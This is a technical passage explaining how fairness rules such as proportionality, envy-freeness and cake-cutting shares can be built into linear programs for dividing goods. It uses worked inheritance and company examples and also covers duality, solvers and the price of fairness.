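maximise Σ_j v_ij y_j, subject to Σ_j v_kj y_j ≤ v_k(M)/n for every other agent k, with each y_j between 0 and 1.

The value c_i is the most that agent i can get from a bundle that every other agent values at no more than their own proportional share. A bundle with 1/n of every resource qualifies, so c_i is at least agent i's proportional share.

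The allocator solves this program once for each agent and then uses the results as constants in its own:

Σ_j v_ij x_ij ≥ c_i for every agent i.

For the three departments, each proportional share is 1/3, and the cake-cutting shares are 5/9, 0.6 and 1. Department 2, for example, can keep all of B, which the other departments don't want, and a third of A, since department 1 would object to more. That is worth 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The company can give every department its cake-cutting share by giving department 1 two thirds of A, department 2 the rest of A and all of B, and department 3 all of C. This allocation has efficiency 14, compared with 15 under envy-freeness and 16 under proportionality. In the envy-free optimum, department 2 gets only 0.5, so envy-freeness does not guarantee the cake-cutting share.

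Sometimes the allocator can't meet every guarantee. For instance, the children's cake-cutting shares are 6.6 and 7, and no division gives both children their share. The allocator can then replace each c_i with θc_i and use another linear program to find the largest θ that works for everyone, which is about 0.87 for the children. Bai and colleagues prove that in the worst case this θ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. It was close to 1 in their tests on 200 random problems with 25 agents and 75 goods, and on 200 problems built from advertisers' bids on Yahoo, with 20 agents and 20 goods.

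Bai and colleagues also point out a weakness of the cake-cutting share. If each agent wants a different good, an agent's share is the whole of the good it wants. But if a second agent with identical tastes joins, the share drops to the proportional share, although the two could each have half of the good. Bai and colleagues' envy-free share, described in the previous section, falls only to half in this case, but in the tests it was often too high for everyone to get at once.

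### Caps and eligibility

An allocator may face limits that have nothing to do with fairness. If the law bars agent i from owning good j, the program needs the constraint x_ij = 0. If agent i has a capacity B_i, and the whole of good j would take up s_ij of it, the constraint is

Σ_j s_ij x_ij ≤ B_i.

Both are linear, but they can rule out the equal split, and then there may be no fair solution. Suppose only child 1 may own the farm. Child 2 values the house and the savings together at 5, exactly half of its total, so it needs all of both. That leaves child 1 with only the farm, worth 4 to it. This is less than half of its total, so no division is proportional. If the limits are the same for every agent, a fair solution still exists as long as each agent can take 1/n of everything.

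One remedy is to change what agents are entitled to. Biburger, Megow and Shahkarami (2026), in *Online Fair Division under Eligibility Constraints*, argue that agents should not be measured against items they could never receive. Their fair share is what an agent would get if each item were divided equally among the agents eligible for it. Most of their paper is about whole items that arrive one at a time and have the same value for every eligible agent, but they credit Sun, Wang and Li with proposing the same share for additive values in general. If E_i is the set of goods that agent i may receive and k_j is the number of agents eligible for good j, the constraint is

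Σ_j v_ij x_ij ≥ Σ_{j in E_i} v_ij/k_j.

Splitting each divisible good among its eligible agents always satisfies this. If only child 1 may own the farm, child 1's fair share rises to 4 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 7 and child 2's falls to 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. The parent's best allocation then gives child 1 the farm and 5/6 of the house, with an efficiency of 14. Child 2 might object, since the rule lowers child 2's fair share because of the ban on owning the farm instead of compensating for it.

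The definition of envy can change in the same way. In the stronger of two versions that Biburger and colleagues study, two agents compare only the items that both could have received. For divisible goods, the envy constraint then sums over only those goods, and the split among eligible agents again satisfies it.

Caps are harder to handle under envy-freeness. In *Existence and Computation of Fair Allocations under Constraints*, Barman, Caragiannis and Shyam (2026) give the example of an agent who cannot receive anything. Under ordinary envy-freeness, nobody else could receive anything either, because that agent would envy them. The usual fix is *feasible envy-freeness*, under which agent i considers only the parts of another bundle that would fit within its own cap. Agent i must also not envy whatever is left unallocated.

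This sensible rule fails the averaging test. In an example from Barman and colleagues, two agents each have a capacity of 1. Agent 1 values good 1 at 2 and good 2 at 1, and each good takes up 1 unit of agent 1's capacity. Agent 2 values each good at 1, but good 1 takes up 1 unit of agent 2's capacity and good 2 takes up 2.

| | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| First allocation | all of good 2 | half of good 1 | half of good 1 |
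| Second allocation | half of good 1 | half of good 1 | all of good 2 |
| Average | a quarter of good 1, half of good 2 | half of good 1 | a quarter of good 1, half of good 2 |

Agent 2 values its own bundle at 0.5 in all three allocations. In the first two, nothing from agent 1's bundle that fits in its capacity is worth more to it. In the first, for instance, it has room for only half of agent 1's good 2, and that half is also worth 0.5. In the average, it could take agent 1's quarter of good 1 and fill the remaining 0.75 of its capacity with 0.375 of good 2. That would be worth 0.625, so agent 2 is envious.

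So no list of linear inequalities can describe feasible envy-freeness. Barman and colleagues prove that a feasibly envy-free allocation always exists, even together with Pareto optimality, and an earlier algorithm finds a feasibly envy-free allocation by solving a series of linear programs. But finding one is much easier than finding the one the allocator likes best.

### Values that level off or jump

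An agent's value for a good may level off. *Fair Allocation of Divisible Goods under Non-Linear Valuations* gives the example of somebody with a small file, who benefits from more memory only until the whole file fits. If the file fills a quarter of the memory and storing all of it is worth 1, a share x of the memory is worth 4x or 1, whichever is smaller.

This value function is *concave* and *piecewise linear*, which means that its graph consists of straight pieces, each no steeper than the one before. Any such function is the smallest of several linear expressions, so the program can handle it with one extra variable for each agent and good. Let z_ij stand for the value that agent i gets from its share of good j. For the memory, the constraints are

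z_ij ≤ 4x_ij and z_ij ≤ 1,

and proportionality becomes Σ_j z_ij ≥ v_i(M)/n. The program can't overstate an agent's value, because every z_ij has to stay below all the pieces, and it has no need to understate it. The equal split is still proportional, since 1/n of a good is worth at least 1/n of the whole when additional amounts are worth less and less. The same device works in the objective if the allocator's own values level off, because maximising pushes the extra variables up to their true values.

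The device fails for envy-freeness because an envy constraint also contains agent i's value for another agent's bundle, and understating that value makes the constraint easier to satisfy. Setting the extra variables for the other bundle to 0 could satisfy the constraint even when agent i envies the other agent.

No cleverer device can work, because the rule fails the averaging test. Suppose agent 1 values each of goods A, B and C at 1 and needs only half of A or of B to get its full value. The other two agents care only about A and B, and value them equally and in proportion to the amount. If agent 1 gets C, agent 2 gets A and agent 3 gets B, nobody is envious, and the same is true if agents 2 and 3 swap bundles. In the average of the two allocations, agents 2 and 3 each hold half of A and half of B. Agent 1 would get a value of 2 from either of those bundles but still has only C, worth 1,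 so it is envious. The capacity example from Barman and colleagues works for the same reason, since the value of the best part of a bundle that fits within a cap also levels off as the bundle grows.

If values jump, even proportionality stops being linear. *Fair Allocation of Divisible Goods under Non-Linear Valuations* studies agents who get nothing from a good until their share reaches a threshold, and its full value after that. For example, a community group may need at least half a hall to hold a dinner. The equal split is still envy-free, but it may be worthless to everybody. With three or more goods, deciding whether any allocation is both envy-free and Pareto optimal is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast algorithm for it. For a single good with piecewise-linear values, the paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

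Without additive values, the allocator can also guarantee agents less. An agent's *maximin share* is the most it can secure by dividing the goods into n bundles, one per agent, and taking the worst one. With additive values and divisible goods, this is the proportional share, which everyone can have in full. But suppose there are n goods and n agents with non-additive values. Agent 1 gets a value of 1/n from each good of which it has at least a 1/n share, while every other agent gets a value of 1 from a good if it has all of it and nothing otherwise. Every agent's maximin share is then 1. To give the other n − 1 agents any value, the allocator must give each of them a whole good, which leaves agent 1 with one good worth 1/n to it. So no method can guarantee every agent more than 1/n of its maximin share.

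### Goods that agents need in fixed proportions

Computing tasks often need resources in a fixed ratio, such as one processor for every four gigabytes of memory, so extra memory without a processor is useless. Economists call such preferences *Leontief preferences*. They are not additive, but both fairness rules become linear again if the allocator gives agents only what they can use.

Parkes and colleagues describe agent i by numbers d_ij, which give the ratio in which it needs the resources, each measured as a fraction of the total supply. They scale these numbers so that the largest is 1. An agent's value for its bundle is then the fraction it can use of the resource it needs most:

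agent i's value = the smallest of x_ij/d_ij, over the resources it needs.

Agent i's bundle is without waste if x_ij = y_i d_ij for every resource j. The single variable y_i then determines the whole bundle and equals agent i's value for it.

1. The supply constraint for resource j is Σ_i y_i d_ij ≤ 1. It has to be "at most", because some of a resource may be of no use to anybody.
2. The equal split is worth 1/n to every agent, because an agent can use all of its 1/n of the resource it needs most. Guaranteeing this amount means y_i ≥ 1/n.
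3. Agent i's value for agent k's bundle is the smallest of y_k d_kj/d_ij. The variable y_k is a common factor, so this equals y_k × g_ik, where g_ik is the smallest of the ratios d_kj/d_ij over the resources agent i needs. The allocator can calculate g_ik in advance, and envy-freeness is y_i ≥ g_ik y_k.

In an example that Parkes and colleagues take from earlier work, two agents share 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of agent 1's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of agent 2's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. As fractions of the supply, agent 1 needs processors and memory in the ratio 1/2 to 1, and agent 2 in the ratio 1 to 1/6. If y_1 and y_2 are the agents' values, the supply constraints are y_1/2 + y_2 ≤ 1 and y_1 + y_2/6 ≤ 1, and the envy constraints are y_1 ≥ y_2/6 and y_2 ≥ y_1/2. Dominant resource fairness makes the two values equal, at 2/3 each, for a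 total of about 1.33. The highest total under these constraints is about 1.45, with y_1 = 10/11 and y_2 = 6/11. This allocation is still envy-free, and both agents still do better than with the equal split.

Taking surplus resources away from an agent doesn't lower that agent's value and can't make anyone else envious. Restricting the program to bundles without waste therefore doesn't reduce the highest total value the allocator can achieve, unless the allocator has to hand everything out. *Envy-Free Allocation of Indivisible Goods under Leontief Preferences* (Inamdar, Jain and Pandey, 2026) imposes that requirement for resources that come in whole units and agents who need some of every resource. If there are at least two resources, an envy-free allocation then always exists, because the allocator can give all of one resource to agent 1 and all the others to agent 2. Every bundle is then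 useless to everyone, so nobody envies anybody. Finding the envy-free allocation with the highest total value is NP-hard in this setting.

With these preferences, fairness can greatly reduce the agents' total value even where the program is easy to solve. Parkes and colleagues prove that with m resources, guaranteeing every agent the value of the equal split can reduce that total by a factor arbitrarily close to m. In their example, m specialists each need a different single resource, and many generalists need all the resources equally. Without fairness constraints, the allocator gives each specialist all of its resource, for a total of m. With 3 resources, 3 specialists and 97 generalists, the allocator must give each generalist 1% of everything to meet the guarantee. That leaves each specialist 3% of its resource, so the total is 0.97 + 0.09 = 1.06 instead of 3.

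Envy-freeness causes nearly the same loss if each specialist also needs a tiny amount of the other resources. A specialist's bundle is then worth a little to every generalist, and each generalist must get at least that much. With enough generalists, these small amounts use up almost all the resources.

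## Solving the program and reading the solution

With two agents, an allocator can usually solve the program by hand. It starts from its favourite allocation and moves goods to the agent who has too little, in the order that reduces the allocator's utility least.

### Two agents by hand

The parent's favourite allocation gives child 1 everything, for an efficiency of 16. Child 2 needs goods that it values at 5. Moving good j from child 1 to child 2 lowers efficiency by u_1j − u_2j and gives child 2 v_2j in value, so the parent should compare goods by the efficiency lost per unit of value to child 2.

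| Good | Parent's loss | Child 2's gain | Loss per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Farm | 6 − 1 = 5 | 5 | 1 |
| House | 7 − 1 = 6 | 3 | 2 |

The savings go to child 2 first, which gives the child a value of 2 and lowers the parent's efficiency by 1. Child 2 still needs a value of 3 and gets it from 3/5 of the farm, which lowers the parent's efficiency by another 3. In total, the parent's efficiency falls from 16 to 12.

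No other division gives child 2 its half with a smaller loss to the parent, because any alternative would have to replace some of the savings or the farm with a good that loses the parent more value for each unit of value child 2 gets from it. Child 1 still has goods that it values at 6.6, which is more than its half, so this is also the best division that is fair to both.

This is the *fractional knapsack* problem, in which a bag of limited capacity is filled with materials that can be cut to any size. The best method is to pack them in order of value per unit of weight, highest first. Here the bag is child 1's bundle, and the weight of each good is child 2's value for it. The bag holds 5, because child 2 must keep goods it values at 5, half of its total of 10. The house goes in first because it has the highest gain for the parent per unit of weight, 2, and it takes up 3. Then 2/5 of the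 farm fills the remaining 2.

Cohler and colleagues prove a similar rule for the special case u = v. Each part of the resource first goes to the agent who values it more. If this leaves agent 1 with less than half, agent 1 also receives parts that agent 2 values more, starting with those where the ratio r of agent 1's value to agent 2's is highest, until it has exactly half. Each unit of value that agent 1 gains this way lowers the total by 1/r − 1, so transferring the parts with the highest ratios first reduces the total least.

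In their setting, agent 2 can't end up with too little. When agent 1 has exactly half, it values the rest at half as well, and agent 2 values every part of that rest more than agent 1 does. An allocator with its own table has no such protection, as this example shows:

| | Good P | Good Q |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's own value | 8 | 2 |
| Agent 2's own value | 5 | 5 |
| Allocator's value if agent 1 has it | 5 | 10 |
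| Allocator's value if agent 2 has it | 0 | 0 |

The allocator prefers to give agent 1 both goods. The loss per unit of agent 2's value is 1 for P and 2 for Q, so the rule moves all of P to agent 2. This gives agent 2 exactly half of its total value but leaves agent 1 with only Q, which it values at 2. To give both agents a value of at least 5, the allocator can give agent 1 at most half of Q. The best fair division therefore splits each good equally, with an efficiency of 7.5.

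So the hand method needs a final check that the agent who gave up goods still has its half. If that agent doesn't, or if both agents are short in the favourite allocation, the allocator has to solve the full program.

### The dual program

The parent can reach the same answer by giving child 2 a bonus. For each good, the parent adds λ times child 2's own value to the parent's value for giving the good to child 2. The parent then gives each good to the child with the higher total, ignoring fairness. Child 1 gets everything when λ is below 0.5. The savings switch to child 2 at λ = 0.5, the farm at 1 and the house at 2. The savings alone give child 2 less than fairness requires, and the savings plus the whole farm give it more. The right bonus is therefore λ = 1, where the children tie for the farm and the parent can split it.

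With more agents, each agent i has its own bonus rate λ_i, which can't be negative.

1. In any proportional allocation, agent i's value for its bundle minus v_i(M)/n is zero or more. Adding λ_i times this surplus to the objective, for every agent, therefore can't lower it.
2. The new objective is Σ_i Σ_j (u_ij + λ_i v_ij) x_ij − Σ_i λ_i v_i(M)/n.
3. Without the fairness constraints, the allocator would maximise this by giving each good to the agent with the highest *score*, u_ij + λ_i v_ij. Let p_j, the *price* of good j, be that highest score.
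4. So no proportional allocation can have an efficiency above Σ_j p_j − Σ_i λ_i v_i(M)/n.

Every choice of the λ's gives such an upper bound. The *dual program* finds the lowest one:

minimise Σ_j p_j − Σ_i λ_i v_i(M)/n

subject to p_j ≥ u_ij + λ_i v_ij for every agent i and good j, and λ_i ≥ 0 for every agent i.

This is also a linear program. *Strong duality*, a basic theorem of linear programming, implies that its lowest bound equals the allocator's best efficiency. Steps 1 and 3 must then hold with equality at the optimum. An agent therefore gets part of a good only if no other agent has a higher score for it, and λ_i is positive only if agent i gets exactly its proportional share.

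For the inheritance, λ_1 = 0 and λ_2 = 1:

| | Farm | House | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child 1's score | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Child 2's score | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Price | 6 | 7 | 4 |

The prices add up to 17. Subtracting λ_2 times child 2's guarantee of 5 leaves 12, the parent's efficiency. Other values of λ_2 give weaker bounds, such as 16 at λ_2 = 0, 13.5 at 0.5 and 14 at 2.

Solvers normally report these numbers along with the shares, sometimes with the opposite sign. A sceptical child can use them to check the result without trusting the software. The child only has to confirm that the division is fair and worth 12 to the parent, and that the scores rule out any fair division worth more.

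λ_i is also the *shadow price* of agent i's guarantee, meaning the amount by which the allocator's best efficiency falls for each unit added to that guarantee. Here, raising child 2's guarantee from 5 to 5.1 would cost the parent 0.1. The section on the cost of fairness uses shadow prices to trace the whole cost curve.

*Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing* (Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi, 2019) uses a similar rule to describe Pareto optimal divisions. A division is Pareto optimal exactly when there are positive weights λ_i such that each good goes only to agents with the highest λ_i v_ij. The allocator's score also includes u_ij, which can favour giving a good to an agent who has little use for it.

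### Scores that include envy

The envy-free program has a multiplier e_ik for every ordered pair of agents, attached to the constraint that agent i must not envy agent k. Multiplying each constraint by its e_ik, adding it to the objective and collecting the terms that contain x_ij gives agent i's score for good j:

u_ij + v_ij Σ_k e_ik − Σ_k e_ki v_kj, where the sums run over all the other agents k.

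The middle term is a bonus for reducing agent i's own envy. The last term subtracts the envy that other agents would feel if agent i had the good. As before, p_j is the highest score for good j. The envy-freeness constraints have zeros on the right-hand side, so nothing is subtracted from the sum of the prices, which equals the best efficiency at the optimum.

For the three departments, the only positive multiplier is the one on the constraint that department 2 does not envy department 1. Moving a unit of good A from department 1 to department 2 lowers the company's value by 6. By department 2's valuation, the move takes 0.6 from department 1's bundle and adds 0.6 to its own, which narrows the gap between them by 1.2. The multiplier is therefore 6/1.2 = 5.

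| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1's score | 10 − 5 × 0.6 = 7 | 1 − 5 × 0.4 = −1 | 1 |
| Department 2's score | 4 + 5 × 0.6 = 7 | 3 + 5 × 0.4 = 5 | 1 |
| Department 3's score | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Price | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Departments 1 and 2 tie for A and share it, while B and C each go to a single department. The prices add up to 15, the envy-free optimum.

The inheritance example has the same solution under both rules, but the multipliers and prices differ. In the envy-free program, the multiplier on child 2's envy constraint is 0.5, and the farm, house and savings have prices of 3.5, 5.5 and 3, which add up to 12. The proportional program's prices of 6, 7 and 4 measure what more of each good would be worth to the parent if child 2's guarantee stayed at 5. But if the farm grew by 10%, child 2 would value the whole inheritance at 10.5, and the guarantee would rise to half of that, 5.25.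 The parent would gain 0.6 from the extra land and lose 0.25 by meeting the higher guarantee, for a net gain of 0.35. This is 10% of the farm's price in the envy-free program, because that price already includes the effect of the higher guarantee.

### Solvers and problem size

With more than two agents, the allocator will usually want to use software to solve the program. For 100 agents and 1,000 goods, both programs have 100,000 variables and 1,000 supply constraints. Proportionality adds 100 constraints, and envy-freeness adds 9,900. Each envy constraint includes two agents' shares of every good, so if every agent puts some value on every good, the envy constraints have about 20 million non-zero coefficients, compared with 100,000 for the proportionality constraints.

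The allocator can halve the 20 million by adding a variable w_i for agent i's value for its own bundle. It defines w_i once and writes each envy constraint as w_i ≥ Σ_j v_ij x_kj, instead of repeating the sum for agent i's bundle 99 times. It can also start without any envy constraints, solve the program, add the constraints that the solution violates, and repeat. A solution that violates none is optimal for the full program, because adding the missing constraints cannot raise the optimum. The company with three departments would need just one of its six envy constraints.

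The oldest standard algorithm is the *simplex method*, which moves from corner to corner of the feasible region until it reaches an optimal one. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that in practice the number of moves grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. Researchers have known since 1972 that some versions need exponentially many moves on specially constructed problems. The paper also proves that the simplex method runs in polynomial time with the scaling and error tolerances typical of good software. *Interior-point methods*, also called barrier methods, approach the optimum through the inside of the region instead.

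A newer algorithm, the *primal-dual hybrid gradient* method (PDHG), runs well on graphics processors (GPUs). It keeps a trial allocation and a trial set of multipliers and repeatedly uses each to correct the other. According to Rothberg's *Hybridizing PDHG and Interior-Point Methods* (2026), PDHG can often be faster than the older methods, but it is typically much less accurate.

PDHG can handle very large programs. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *D-PDLP*, spread its calculations over several GPUs, but one machine still had to read the whole program. Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, removed that limit during the solve. With eight GPUs, they solved a program with 1.2 billion variables and 6.3 billion non-zero coefficients in 9.9 minutes, whereas an earlier study had needed 21 hours on ordinary processors. Their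 largest program had 13.6 billion variables and 40.8 billion non-zeros, spread over 76 GPUs.

By comparison, an envy-free program for 1,000 agents and 3,000 goods would have about 6 billion non-zeros. But size is only a rough guide to difficulty. Deza and colleagues needed eight hours on eight older GPUs to solve one of the smallest problems they tried, which had 125 million non-zeros, and they did not solve a harder version of the same size.

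Most allocators won't need a GPU. The software company Gurobi, in *Using GPUs to Solve LPs vs MIPs*, advises that most of today's linear programs still run faster with simplex or barrier methods. The choice of software can matter more than the hardware. On 65 test programs, Mittelmann, in *Latest Progress in Optimization Software*, found that the fastest solver on a desktop processor, COPT, solved all 65 in an average of 25 seconds. The fastest on a GPU solved 64 in an average of 21 seconds. HiGHS, a free solver, solved 49 on the desktop processor, with an average of 556 seconds. (The averages are a type of geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very slow runs.)

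Rounding the input of a linear program can cause large errors. Bach and colleagues cite an industrial test problem in which random changes of 0.1% to some coefficients of one constraint made the original solution violate it by 150% on average. That constraint has large positive and negative terms that nearly cancel. In a proportionality constraint for goods, every coefficient is zero or positive, so an error of 0.1% in an agent's values can leave that agent at most about 0.2% below its fair share. Bach and colleagues repeat the usual advice to enter whole numbers where possible. With three agents, the allocator can follow it by multiplying the proportionality constraint by 3 instead of typing 0.333 for a third.

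### How many goods the agents share

Joint ownership of a house or a company is inconvenient, so the allocator may care how many goods it has to split. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi count *sharings*. The number of sharings of a good is one less than its number of owners, so a good with a single owner has none.

A corner of the feasible region has few sharings, however many goods there are. *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing* (Segal-Halevi, 2019) gives the argument, which adapts easily to the allocator's program.

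1. Turn every fairness constraint into an equation by adding a *slack variable*, the amount by which the agent's value exceeds the requirement. With m goods and n agents, the proportional program then has m + n equations.
2. At a corner, the number of non-zero variables is at most the number of equations, so at most m + n shares and slack variables are positive.
3. Each of the m goods needs at least one owner, which accounts for m positive shares. At most n positive shares remain, so there are at most n sharings.
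4. The envy-free program has n(n − 1) fairness constraints, so by the same argument it has at most n(n − 1) sharings.

Each fairness constraint that holds with strict inequality has a positive slack variable, which counts toward the limit on non-zero variables in step 2. The number of sharings is therefore at most the number of fairness constraints that hold with equality. In both the inheritance and the envy-free solution for the departments, only one fairness constraint holds with equality, and the agents share one good.

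With 100 agents and 1,000 goods, at least 900 goods stay whole under proportionality. The bound for envy-freeness is 9,900 sharings, enough to split every good several times, so it does not guarantee that any good stays whole. It is more useful when there are few agents. With five agents and 1,000 goods, at most 20 goods are split under envy-freeness and at most 5 under proportionality.

If fairness is the only aim, n − 1 sharings are enough. Segal-Halevi proves this for proportionality by dropping one agent's constraint and maximising that agent's value instead, which leaves one equation fewer. An allocator with its own objective can't make that substitution. In the example with goods P and Q, the allocator reaches its maximum efficiency of 7.5 only by splitting both goods, which makes two sharings for two agents. Giving 5/8 of P to agent 1 and everything else to agent 2 would need only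 one sharing, but would lower the allocator's efficiency to about 3.1.

The scores also show why there are so few sharings. Two agents can share a good only if their scores for it tie. The allocator can adjust n numbers, the λ_i, and so can create about n ties. Any further ties come from coincidences among the values in the tables.

Finding the fair division with the fewest sharings is much harder. Segal-Halevi proves that even with two agents, deciding whether a fair division with no sharings exists is NP-hard.

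### When several solutions are best

Coincidences do happen, especially when people give their values in round numbers. Suppose the parent valued the savings in child 2's hands at 1 instead of 2. Moving them would then cost 2 for 2 units of child 2's value, or 1 per unit, the same as the farm. The parent could use any mixture of the two to give child 2 its 5, and the efficiency would always be 11. Two of these mixtures are corners:

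| | Child 2 gets | Child 1's value | Child 2's value | Sharings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First corner | the farm | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Second corner | the savings and 60% of the farm | 6.6 | 5 | 1 |

The division the family gets can depend on the solver's method. As *A New Crossover Algorithm for LP Inspired by the Spiral Dynamic* (2024) explains, the simplex method returns a corner of the set of best solutions, interior-point methods approach a central point of that set, and the result of methods like PDHG can depend on the starting point. In this example, an interior-point method would give child 2 roughly two thirds of the savings and three quarters of the farm, so the children would share both goods even though they don't need to share either.

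A step called *crossover* turns such a solution into a corner. Crossover can take a long time after PDHG, according to *Backing PDHG into a Corner* (2025). An allocator that wants few sharings should ask for a corner solution, also called a *basic solution*, and check whether the solver ran crossover.

Even then, the solver might return either corner. The allocator can choose between them by solving a second program that keeps the efficiency at 11 as a constraint and maximises something else. If the parent maximised the children's total value, the solver would return the second corner, where that total is 11.6 instead of 11.

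The best solution can be unique even when scores tie. In the original inheritance, the children tie for the farm, but child 2 needs exactly 60% of it, so only one division is best.

The multipliers can also have more than one best value. Suppose child 2 valued the farm at 3, the house at 2 and the savings at 5, with the parent's original table unchanged. The savings alone would give child 2 exactly half, and giving them to child 2 would reduce the parent's value by 1. Every λ_2 from 0.2 to 5/3 would give the correct bound of 15, and a solver might report any of them. Lowering child 2's guarantee slightly would increase the parent's value by 0.2 per unit, because child 1 would get back some of the savings. Raising it would reduce the parent's value by 5/3 per unit, because child 2 would need part of the farm. An allocator that wants to know the effect of changing the guarantee should therefore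 solve the program again with the new guarantee instead of relying on a single reported multiplier.

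## How much fairness costs the allocator

In the inheritance example, fairness lowers the parent's efficiency from 16 to 12. The *price of fairness* is the best efficiency without fairness constraints divided by the best efficiency with them, so the parent's price is 16/12, or about 1.33. For the company with three departments, the price is 1 under proportionality, so it loses no efficiency, and 16/15, or about 1.07, under envy-freeness. In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) instead express the loss as a fraction of the unconstrained optimum, which is 25% for the parent and about 6% for the company under envy-freeness.

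An allocator that has both tables of values can calculate how much efficiency it loses to fairness by solving the program with and without the fairness constraints. A ministry deciding whether to promise fairness in all its future allocations doesn't have those tables yet, so it needs to know how large the loss could be. The worst-case loss can be far larger than the loss in a typical problem.

### The cost curve

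Let F(t) be the allocator's best efficiency when it guarantees every agent a fraction t (called α earlier) of its proportional share. F(0) is the unconstrained optimum and F(1) is the proportional optimum. As t increases from 0 to 1, F never rises. It is piecewise linear and concave, meaning that it falls at a constant or increasing rate.

1. Raising t only rules out allocations and never adds any, so F cannot rise.
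2. Take two levels, s and t, and the best allocation at each. The average of the two allocations satisfies the constraints at the level halfway between s and t, because the shares and the level enter the constraints linearly. Its efficiency is the average of F(s) and F(t), so F at the halfway level is at least that average. The same holds for any other weighted average, which makes F concave.
3. In the dual program, the allocator now minimises Σ_j p_j − t Σ_i λ_i v_i(M)/n. The level t appears only in this objective, so the corners of the dual's feasible region are the same for every t. Each corner gives a straight line in t. F(t) is the lowest of these lines, and there are finitely many of them, so its graph consists of straight pieces.

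For the two children, the curve has one kink, at t = 0.4, where child 2 has all the savings and starts to receive part of the farm.

| t | Child 2's guarantee | Child 2 gets | Parent's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 16 |
| 0.2 | 1 | half of the savings | 15.5 |
| 0.4 | 2 | the savings | 15 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | the savings and 30% of the farm | 13.5 |
| 1 | 5 | the savings and 60% of the farm | 12 |
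| 1.18 | 5.89 | the savings and 78% of the farm | 11.11 |

The shadow price of child 2's guarantee is 0.5 below the kink and 1 above it. The curve extends past full proportionality to t = 1.18, where it ends because no division gives both children more than 5.89.

Because of concavity, going halfway to proportionality never loses more than half as much efficiency as going all the way. The parent loses 1.5 by going halfway and 4 by going all the way. Kinks are natural places to stop, because efficiency falls faster beyond them. A parent willing to give up at most 0.75 of efficiency per unit of child 2's value would give child 2 the savings and keep the farm for child 1.

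The company's curve is quite different. It is flat at 16 until t = 1.2, because the company's favourite allocation already gives department 2 a value of 0.4, which is 1.2 times the proportional share of 1/3. Proportionality therefore doesn't reduce efficiency, and neither does a guarantee 20% higher. After that, department 2 needs part of good A, and each unit of value it gains lowers efficiency by 10. The curve ends at t = 1.875, where departments 1 and 2 both have a value of 0.625 and the efficiency is 13.75.

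The allocator can trace such a curve in a few runs of the solver. The multipliers from each run define a straight line that touches the curve at that t and never falls below it elsewhere. For the parent, the line at t = 0 is 16 − 2.5t and the line at t = 1 is 17 − 5t. They cross at t = 0.4, at a height of 15. A third run at t = 0.4 gives an efficiency of exactly 15, so a concave curve cannot have any other kink between 0 and 1. If the third run had given less than 15, there would be more pieces to find, and the allocator would repeat the procedure on each side. (At t = 0 the solver may report a multiplier below 0.5, since several are valid there, and the allocator then needs an extra run or two.)

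The same proof of concavity works if each agent has its own guarantee and the allocator raises only one of them. Raising one guarantee at a time can be more informative than using a single t for everyone, since the loss of efficiency often comes from one or two agents. In the inheritance example, the parent could raise child 1's guarantee from 5 to 6.6 without losing any efficiency.

### Partial envy-freeness

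The proof of concavity fails for the corresponding relaxation of envy-freeness,

Σ_j v_ij (x_ij − t x_kj) ≥ 0,

because t now multiplies the shares. If one allocation satisfies the constraint at level s and another at level t, their average need not satisfy it at the level halfway between.

The company's curve shows the failure. Let a be the fraction of good A that moves from department 1 to department 2. Department 2's constraint is 0.6a + 0.4 ≥ 0.6t(1 − a), so the smallest sufficient a is (3t − 2)/(3 + 3t) once t exceeds 2/3. Each unit of A moved costs the company 6, which gives

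F(t) = 10 + 10/(1 + t) for t between 2/3 and 1.

This equals 16 at t = 2/3 and 15 at t = 1, but halfway between them it is about 15.45, less than the average of 15.5. The curve is therefore convex rather than concave, and it isn't piecewise linear. It falls at a rate of 3.6 per unit of t at the start and 2.5 at the end, so the last steps towards envy-freeness reduce efficiency the least. An allocator that assumed they reduced it the most could settle for partial envy-freeness when full envy-freeness would have reduced efficiency only a little more.

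The curve is concave if the allocator instead permits a fixed amount of envy, such as a fraction 1 − t of each agent's value for all the resources. The proof then applies because t appears only on the right-hand side of the constraint, multiplied by a constant. Under this rule, the company's efficiency stays at 16 until t = 0.8 and then falls linearly to 15.

### The worst case when the allocator's values are unrelated to the agents'

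If the allocator's values are non-negative but otherwise unrestricted, the worst-case price of fairness is exactly n, the number of agents, for both proportionality and envy-freeness.

The price of fairness is at most n because the equal split is always fair. Without fairness constraints, the allocator gets the largest entry in each column of its table. With the equal split, it gets the average of each column. The average of n non-negative numbers is at least 1/n of the largest, so the equal split gives the allocator at least 1/n of the unconstrained optimum.

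The price of fairness reaches n when all agents value the goods alike and the allocator uses the same values but counts only the goods that go to one agent. Suppose every agent values good j at v_j, with a total of V. The allocator values good j at v_j if agent 1 gets it and at 0 otherwise, so its unconstrained optimum is V. Each of the other n − 1 agents must get a bundle worth at least V/n, which leaves agent 1 with at most V/n, so the best fair efficiency is V/n.

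In this example, the allocator values the goods in the same proportions as the agents who must be satisfied, so there is no good it can give away with little loss of efficiency. A small disagreement about the goods lowers the price of fairness a lot. Suppose two agents both value goods P and Q at 5 each, and the allocator gains only from what agent 1 receives, valuing P at 9 and Q at 1. It can give P to agent 1 and Q to agent 2, for an efficiency of 9 out of a possible 10, so the price of fairness is 1.11 instead of 2.

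The proof also gives an upper bound on the price for a particular problem, which the allocator can find without solving a linear program, by comparing the largest entry in each column with the column's average. The bound is 16/10 = 1.6 for the parent, whose true price is 1.33, and 1.92 for the company, whose true price is 1.07. If the allocator's values for each good differ by at most a factor of r between agents, the equal split secures at least 1/r of the optimum, so the price is at most r regardless of the number of agents.

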